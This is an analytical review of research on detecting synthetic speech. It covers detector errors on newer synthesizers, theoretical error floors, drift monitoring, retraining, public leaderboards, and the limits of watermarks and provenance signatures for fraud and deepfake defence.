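Berisha and colleagues reused the results of Kwok and colleagues, who had paired each synthesizer with nine kinds of genuine speech. They took the best of the three detectors and sorted the synthetic speech by release year *y* and the genuine speech by setting *d*, such as audiobooks, meetings or interviews. They then averaged the equal error rates (EERs):

$$\overline{\text{EER}}(d,y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M(y)|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M(y)}\frac{1}{|\mathcal K(d)|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K(d)}\text{EER}_{k,m}$$

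Here ℳ(*y*) is the set of synthesizers from year *y*, and 𝒦(*d*) is the set of genuine collections from setting *d*. Errors were low for synthesizers from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024 in nearly every setting. The other two detectors showed the same trend. The paper shows the yearly averages in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.

The detector's genuine training speech came from VCTK, the corpus used to build ASVspoof 2019, and the detector stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows how a detector performs on newer synthesizers when nobody updates it, but not how an updated detector would have done on the 2024 speech.

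The 2024 group differs from the older ones in more than age. Most of the older synthetic speech comes from ASVspoof, so it resembles the detector's training data more closely. One of the 2024 datasets, LlamaPartialSpoof, contains clips that are only partly synthetic. Such clips are hard for a detector that gives each clip a single score, regardless of when they were made.

The years also appear to be those of the datasets rather than the synthesizers. MLAAD is in the 2024 group, but *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?* (Xiao and Vu, 2026) lists versions of Tacotron 2 and Griffin-Lim, an algorithm from the 1980s, in the English part of MLAAD. Some of the rise for 2024 may therefore come from unfamiliar datasets rather than better synthesis.

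Berisha and colleagues also found larger errors for conversation than for read speech, but differences in microphones may explain much of the gap. Kwok and colleagues found that the same detector's average error doubled when a distant microphone replaced the headsets in the meeting corpus, and that noisy or accented audiobooks were harder for it than meetings recorded on headsets.

### Conditions multiply while data add up

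Berisha and colleagues' explanation starts with a count. If a detector needs *n* training clips for every combination of conditions, the total is

$$N=n\prod_{i=1}^{8}c_i$$

where *c*₁ to *c*₈ are the numbers of devices, environments, codecs, kinds of platform processing, speaking styles, languages, accents and types of synthesizer. Take only ten devices, ten environments, ten codecs and 20 languages. Each new synthesizer then adds 20,000 combinations, or two million clips at 100 clips each. Nobody collects data that fast, and Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt".

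In the ASVspoof 2021 competition, the best entry's error fell for 42 days while its developers could test on a fixed set of recordings. On day 43 the organizers introduced new synthesizers and compression methods, and the error jumped above its starting level.

Fifty synthesizers and the conditions above make a million combinations, but a detector needs data from every one only if it learns nothing about one combination from another. If it could learn each factor separately, it would need data from only 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 50 = 100 settings. Berisha and colleagues reply that the differences between genuine and synthetic speech vary too much between conditions for a detector to transfer what it has learned.

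The evidence is mixed. When Xue and colleagues trained a detector on calls through two apps, it also made fewer errors on calls through five others. XLS-R detectors trained on English and Chinese did well in most of SpeechFake's 46 languages. But Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed found that some combinations of echo, volume control and compression caused false alarms that testing each effect alone could miss.

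Developers can also use software to add variety to their training data. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a technical report from the Amphion Team, describes a detector whose training program alters about half of the clips with one or two of eight kinds of effect, including noise, echo, codecs and packet loss. That gives 36 combinations of effects without new recordings, and the team found that these alterations mattered a lot in difficult conditions. But altering clips can't supply speech from synthesizers that don't exist yet, or natural speech in accents missing from the data.

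### Attackers choose the weakest condition

A detector's average miss rate across synthesizers is a poor measure of how well it stops a determined attacker. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of the clips from each of 99 synthesizers and 90% of those from one more. Its average miss rate is about 1%, but an attacker who finds the hundredth synthesizer succeeds nine times out of ten.

In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested each of eight detectors against each of 17 synthesizers and vocoders. No detector was reliable against all of them. Synthesizers that use neural codecs or flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into speech, evaded even the best detectors most consistently. The researchers assumed an attacker who uses public software and can't see inside the detector, so a forger could exploit these weaknesses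 simply by choosing a recent program.

A fraudster can choose the synthesizer but not the victim's language or the bank's phone system, and may not know which synthesizer will fool the detector until a call succeeds. Limiting how often strangers can query a detector slows this search. The worst case also matters less to a service that sorts thousands of ordinary clips, because most of the people who made them were not thinking about detectors.

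### How much error is unavoidable

Some synthetic recordings may be so similar to genuine ones that no detector could tell them apart. Berisha and colleagues argue that this overlap "guarantees a non-zero error floor for any detector", and that it grows as synthesizers improve and as noise and compression hide the remaining differences.

A simple bound gives the size of that floor. Let *P* be the probability distribution of genuine recordings and *Q* that of synthetic ones. Any detector flags some set *A* of possible recordings, so its false alarm rate *F* is *P*(*A*) and its miss rate *M* is 1 − *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set:

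$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|Q(A)-P(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Adding the two error rates gives

$$F+M=1-\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

At the EER threshold *F* and *M* are equal, so

$$\text{EER}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\text{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

Suppose that even a perfect analysis could only sort recordings into four groups:

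| Signs of synthesis | Share of genuine recordings | Share of synthetic recordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2% | 68 points |
| Faint | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Clear | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Strong | 2% | 70% | 68 points |

The differences add up to 160 points, and half of that is 80, so the distance is 0.8. The two error rates must then total at least 20%, so the EER can't fall below 10%. A detector that flags the "clear" and "strong" groups reaches this limit, with 10% false alarms and 10% misses.

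More speech can lower the floor. A majority vote over three clips from the same source would cut the error in this example from 10% to 2.8% if the clips gave independent evidence. Clips from one synthesizer often share the same traces, so the real gain would be smaller. Compression can raise the floor, because a codec that treats all recordings alike can reduce the distance between the distributions but can't increase it. The floor may therefore be higher on a phone line than in a studio.

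The claim of a non-zero error floor is almost certainly true but of very little use to a user. A floor of 0.01% would hardly matter to a bank, while one of 10% would make a detector nearly useless for screening calls. Berisha and colleagues did not measure the overlap, and we can't infer it from high error rates, because a better detector might succeed on the same recordings.

Low error rates are more informative. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* notes that the EER is an upper bound on the error of an ideal detector. By the inequality above, if a detector has an EER of 1%, the distance is at least 0.98 for the recordings in the test. But some of that distance may come from differences in microphones or file preparation rather than from synthesis.

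More natural speech is not necessarily harder to detect. Developers mostly try to please listeners, and King expects inaudible artefacts to remain in every synthetic waveform. A forger who trains a synthesizer against a public detector, though, could remove exactly the traces that detector uses.

### Better fakes or merely unfamiliar ones

Müller and colleagues' *Harder or Different?* separates these two causes. Their formula splits a detector's loss on new data into "hardness", which remains after training on the new data, and "difference", which such training removes. To check that the method can find hardness at all, they cut ASVspoof 2019 clips to a quarter of a second, which leaves any detector with less evidence. They then applied it to two newer collections. Each cell gives the total increase in EER, followed by the part due to hardness, in percentage points:

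| Detector | Quarter-second clips | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake set | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 17.7 / 13.4 | 26.6 / 1.7 | 78.2 / −1.5 |
| RawNet2 | 33.4 / 30.4 | 18.1 / −2.2 | 40.6 / −6.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 23.1 / 11.8 | 14.2 / 0.1 | 30.3 / 0.1 |
| Whisper | 25.1 / 8.4 | 15.2 / 0.1 | 31.4 / −0.5 |

Shortening the clips made synthetic speech much harder to detect. The synthetic speech in the new collections was barely harder in itself, but it was unfamiliar to the detectors. Müller and colleagues conclude that larger detectors alone are unlikely to help.

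The newest recordings in this experiment date from 2022 or earlier, so it can't show whether detectors keep up with the 2024 synthesizers. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Ge and Yamagishi, 2025) comes closer to answering that. It uses the English speech of 54 text-to-speech systems from MLAAD and groups them by the dataset version that introduced them, from version 2 to version 7. Later versions mostly contain more advanced systems.

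Their largest detector, built on an XLS-R encoder with two billion parameters, had trained on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. They fine-tuned it on eight hours of synthetic speech from one version, plus as much genuine speech, and tested it on other clips:

| Fine-tuning data | EER, version 2 systems | EER, version 6 systems | EER, version 7 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 5.40% | 6.42% |
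| Version 2 | 0.05% | 2.65% | 3.99% |
| Version 6 | 0.23% | 1.19% | 1.52% |
| Version 7 | 0.05% | 0.96% | 0.57% |

Without fine-tuning, the EER on the newest systems was 16 times as high as on the oldest. A detector fine-tuned on version 2 has an EER 3.94 points higher on version 7 speech than on version 2 speech. Under the formula from *Harder or Different?*, 0.52 points of this increase arise because the newer synthesizers are harder to detect. The other 3.42 come from unfamiliarity and disappear with training on version 7.

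All of the genuine speech in both training and testing came from the M-AILABS audiobooks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the detector learning what M-AILABS sounds like, which would also explain why old synthetic speech helped against new systems. The results do not show how well detectors handle new synthesizers combined with meetings or interviews, where Berisha and colleagues found the largest errors. Rerunning the cross-test with an updated detector would fill this gap, but nobody appears to have done so.

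### Retraining over time

The table from Wang and colleagues also shows that a detector makes more errors when it is updated late. A detector trained on version 6 but not on version 7 had an EER of 1.52% on the newest systems, against 0.57% for one fully up to date. Half an hour of new speech barely helped in either case. With version 7 speech, the EER was still 6.35% after half an hour, then fell to 5.36% after two hours and 2.23% after four.

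An operator also has to notice that an update is due. Wang and colleagues measured "drift", the distance between new synthetic speech and a reference set, using the numbers that a detector computes just before its verdict. For each of these numbers, they compared its distribution in the two sets:

$$D=\sum_i\sum_n\big|F_i(s_n)-F_i^{\text{ref}}(s_n)\big|\,(s_n-s_{n-1})$$

Here *F*ᵢ(*s*) is the share of new recordings whose *i*-th number is at most *s*, and *F*ᵢʳᵉᶠ(*s*) is the same share in the reference set. Newer synthesizers tended to drift further. In one test on 12 synthesizers, drift rose for the latest ones even though the largest detector still classified all of them perfectly. Drift can therefore give early warning, but it doesn't measure errors.

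This calculation uses recordings already known to be synthetic, which a live service doesn't have. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) proposes a monitor that needs no labels and instead compares each incoming recording with two profiles from the detector's training data, one of genuine speech and one of synthetic speech. The monitor reduced the number of synthetic recordings that passed as genuine. It also detected drift in genuine speech, which matters because a new phone model can disturb a detector as much as a new synthesizer can. But a fake that closely resembles familiar genuine speech wouldn't trigger an alarm, so monitoring offers little protection if the two kinds of speech come to overlap.

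Updates can also make a detector forget. When developers train it only on the newest speech, it may lose the ability to recognize older synthesizers, which forgers can still use. Xiao and Vu studied this by updating three detectors on 19 synthesizers, one after another. They compared four methods:

- training only on the new speech
- mixing in a small store of earlier recordings, known as replay
- penalizing changes from the previous version's verdicts
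- training the detector to gather genuine speech closely together and push everything else away

Replay most consistently had the lowest average error, whatever the order of the synthesizers. Penalizing changes made the two smaller detectors much worse in some orders. The method that gathers genuine speech together became unstable in the largest detector, especially when genuine speech came from many people. But replay requires an operator to keep old recordings, which a bank's privacy rules may forbid.

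Ten of the 19 synthesizers were trained on the same recordings, a corpus called LJSpeech. Detectors trained on one or two of these ten usually had an EER close to zero on the rest, even though the synthesizers differed in design. Xiao and Vu conclude that a synthesizer's training data leave traces at least as important as those of its design. But LJSpeech contains only one speaker, a woman, while the genuine clips came from 2,339 audiobook readers, so the detectors may have learned to recognize her voice. The order was also not chronological, and the synthesizers date from 2023 or earlier.

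Other results support replay. In *Rehearsal with Auxiliary-Informed Sampling for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Febrinanto, Moore and colleagues (2025) stored a more varied set of old recordings and reached an average EER of 1.953% over five rounds of updates. *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026) instead leaves the old detector unchanged and adds a small trainable module for the new speech.

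The supply of training data is growing too. *MLAAD* covered 140 text-to-speech models in version 9 and now covers 205. *AUDETER* (2025) introduced three million clips from 11 recent text-to-speech models and 10 vocoders, and training existing detectors on them cut the error rate by 44% to 52%.

All of these methods need speech samples from the new synthesizer. A detector's developer can generate eight hours of speech from a public program in about a day, but must wait for victims to come forward with recordings if the synthesizer is private or a heavily modified version of a public one.

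### Near-perfect scores on public leaderboards

The strongest claim that detectors are keeping pace comes from a company press release. Business Standard's *Neural Defend ranked #1 in the world for audio deepfake detection* (2026) reports that two of Neural Defend's detectors each made three errors on 4,524 clips, an accuracy of 99.93%. Podonos, a firm that evaluates voice technology, runs the leaderboard behind the ranking and confirms the score on its website. By then, 13 of the 28 systems exceeded 95% accuracy, up from four of 16 in an earlier round described in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

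The Podonos test's strengths include its coverage of six file formats and about 25 recent synthesizers, among them ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Another strength is that companies submit verdicts rather than scores, so they have to fix their thresholds in advance. Podonos deliberately leaves out the equal error rate (EER).

The genuine speech is much easier for detectors to classify. Podonos' *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* repository page lists its sources as VCTK, LJSpeech and LibriTTS, which are all public collections of people reading English aloud. VCTK gave the lowest error of the nine kinds of genuine speech in the cross-test. The leaderboard has no phone calls, conversations, background music or languages other than English.

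Podonos publishes the clips so that companies can run their own detectors, but it keeps the labels secret. Anyone could still identify the genuine clips by comparing them with the three public collections. Nothing suggests that a company did this, but a detector trained on those collections might recognize the genuine clips even if nobody intended it to.

One of the two winning detectors, ARCAS 290M, did much worse on the social media clips in ML-ITW, where it missed about a fifth of the synthetic ones. The detector may have kept up with new synthesizers on clean English speech but still work less well on uploaded clips in 14 languages.

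Freely available detectors have done much worse. In the round with 16 systems, all nine of them scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, including two trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 data. Poorly set thresholds explain some of this. One detector called every clip synthetic, and AASIST3 missed 98% of the synthetic clips while flagging only 6% of the genuine ones. Podonos later announced that an open model had passed 95%. Newer training data are therefore not enough by themselves, but companies with secret data aren't the only ones that can build good detectors.

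Two other leaderboards support the same conclusion. On DFBench (2025), the best system was right on 98.9% of synthetic clips and 94.4% of genuine ones. It therefore flagged 5.6% of genuine clips as fake, so in a service that receives few fakes, most flagged clips would be genuine. *Speech DF Arena* (2026) combines 14 public test sets. The leader in August 2026 had an average EER of 1.104%, according to its developer, Modulate (2026). Modulate also notes that the test sets cover only English and Mandarin and do not measure phone calls from end to end.

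Public test sets also make it hard to tell whether detectors have improved or have just been trained on similar speech. The detector in *Teffic-Audio* reached an EER of 1.454% over all 14 sets together, but ten of the 14 come from a dataset or competition that also supplied some of its training speech, and none is newer than 2024. Still, some of the 2024 speech that an old detector failed on in the yearly chart comes from CodecFake, which is also among the 14 sets, so an updated detector can evidently handle speech of this kind when the genuine speech is familiar.

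### Watermarks under the same distortions

A synthesizer can watermark its speech by hiding an inaudible message in it, which a separate program then looks for. The message can stay just as easy to find even if the speech becomes more natural.

*A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* compared two watermarking systems, Timbre and AudioSeal, with two detectors on the same recordings. Wu, Ge and colleagues embedded one 16-bit message in every genuine clip and the exact opposite in every synthetic clip. For each bit *l*, the watermark reader gives a score *s*ₗ that is higher when the bit is more likely to be 1. The overall score is

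$$s=\frac{2}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}r_l\,s_l$$

where *L* is the number of bits and *r*ₗ is 1 if the "genuine" message has a 1 in that place and −1 if it has a 0. A high score means the clip carries the "genuine" message. This made it possible to compute an EER for watermarks too. The researchers then applied 17 distortions to the ASVspoof 2019 test clips, including these:

| Distortion | AASIST | XLS-R with AASIST | Timbre | AudioSeal |
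|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random noise | 18.06% | 1.95% | 17.60% | 15.83% |
| Room echo | 35.49% | 4.41% | 0.00% | 57.08% |
| Opus, 1 to 31 kbps | 36.27% | 27.55% | 17.35% | 47.38% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 1.66% | 0.27% | 0.01% | 97.40% |
| WavTokenizer (neural codec) | 17.84% | 15.92% | 50.12% | 60.95% |
| Changed speed | 66.53% | 44.42% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Changed pitch | 66.12% | 48.36% | 52.62% | 47.30% |
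| Average of all 17 | 23.77% | 12.41% | 8.87% | 24.29% |

The Timbre watermark was the most robust of the four systems on average, but the AudioSeal watermark did slightly worse than the AASIST detector. Both detectors performed much worse when the speed was changed, while both watermarks were almost unaffected. Noise harmed the watermarks far more than it harmed the detector with XLS-R. All four systems failed when the pitch was changed by up to five semitones. Any audio editor can change the pitch, though a large change would also make a cloned voice sound less like its owner.

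The Opus result is pessimistic for voice notes, since four of the six bitrates tested were 8 kbps or lower. More importantly, the test is optimistic because every clip, synthetic or genuine, carried a watermark. In practice, almost no genuine recordings have one, and a forger can use a synthesizer that doesn't add one or remove the watermarking step from an open-source program.

Although a watermark is strong evidence that a clip is synthetic, failing to find one proves very little. Suppose 60% of synthetic clips come from synthesizers that add a watermark, and 90% of those watermarks survive compression. A search for watermarks would then find 54% of the synthetic clips and miss the other 46%. If half of the clips a newsroom receives are synthetic and no genuine clip triggers the search, a clip with no detected watermark still has a 32% chance of being synthetic. The chance would be higher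 if many of the synthetic clips came from serious forgers, who have good reason to avoid watermarks.

### What provenance records can add

Provenance records instead authenticate genuine recordings. A phone or recorder can sign a file as it creates it, using a secret key in the device. Anyone can later check the signature to confirm which device made the file and that nobody has changed it since. This doesn't require the makers of synthesizers to cooperate, and better synthesis doesn't weaken the signature.

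A signature added by the phone that made a recording can help show that the recording is genuine when a politician has dismissed it as a deepfake. It can't expose a fake, because a genuine file may also be unsigned if it came from an older phone, a messaging app compressed it or someone removed the signature. Converting or re-recording a voice note breaks the signature, just as it changes the file's hash. A signature also doesn't prove that a person spoke, since someone can play a synthetic voice to a phone that signs its recordings. People who leak calls may avoid signatures that could identify their phones.

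Berisha and colleagues list several protections to use alongside detectors, including recording-time signatures, credentials that show a user is human, challenges that a caller must answer, and confirmation through another channel. Confirmation through another channel may be the simplest for a bank. If a caller asks for a large transfer, an employee can hang up and call the customer on the number on file. This works even against a synthesizer that is new to every detector, unless the fraudster also controls the customer's phone.
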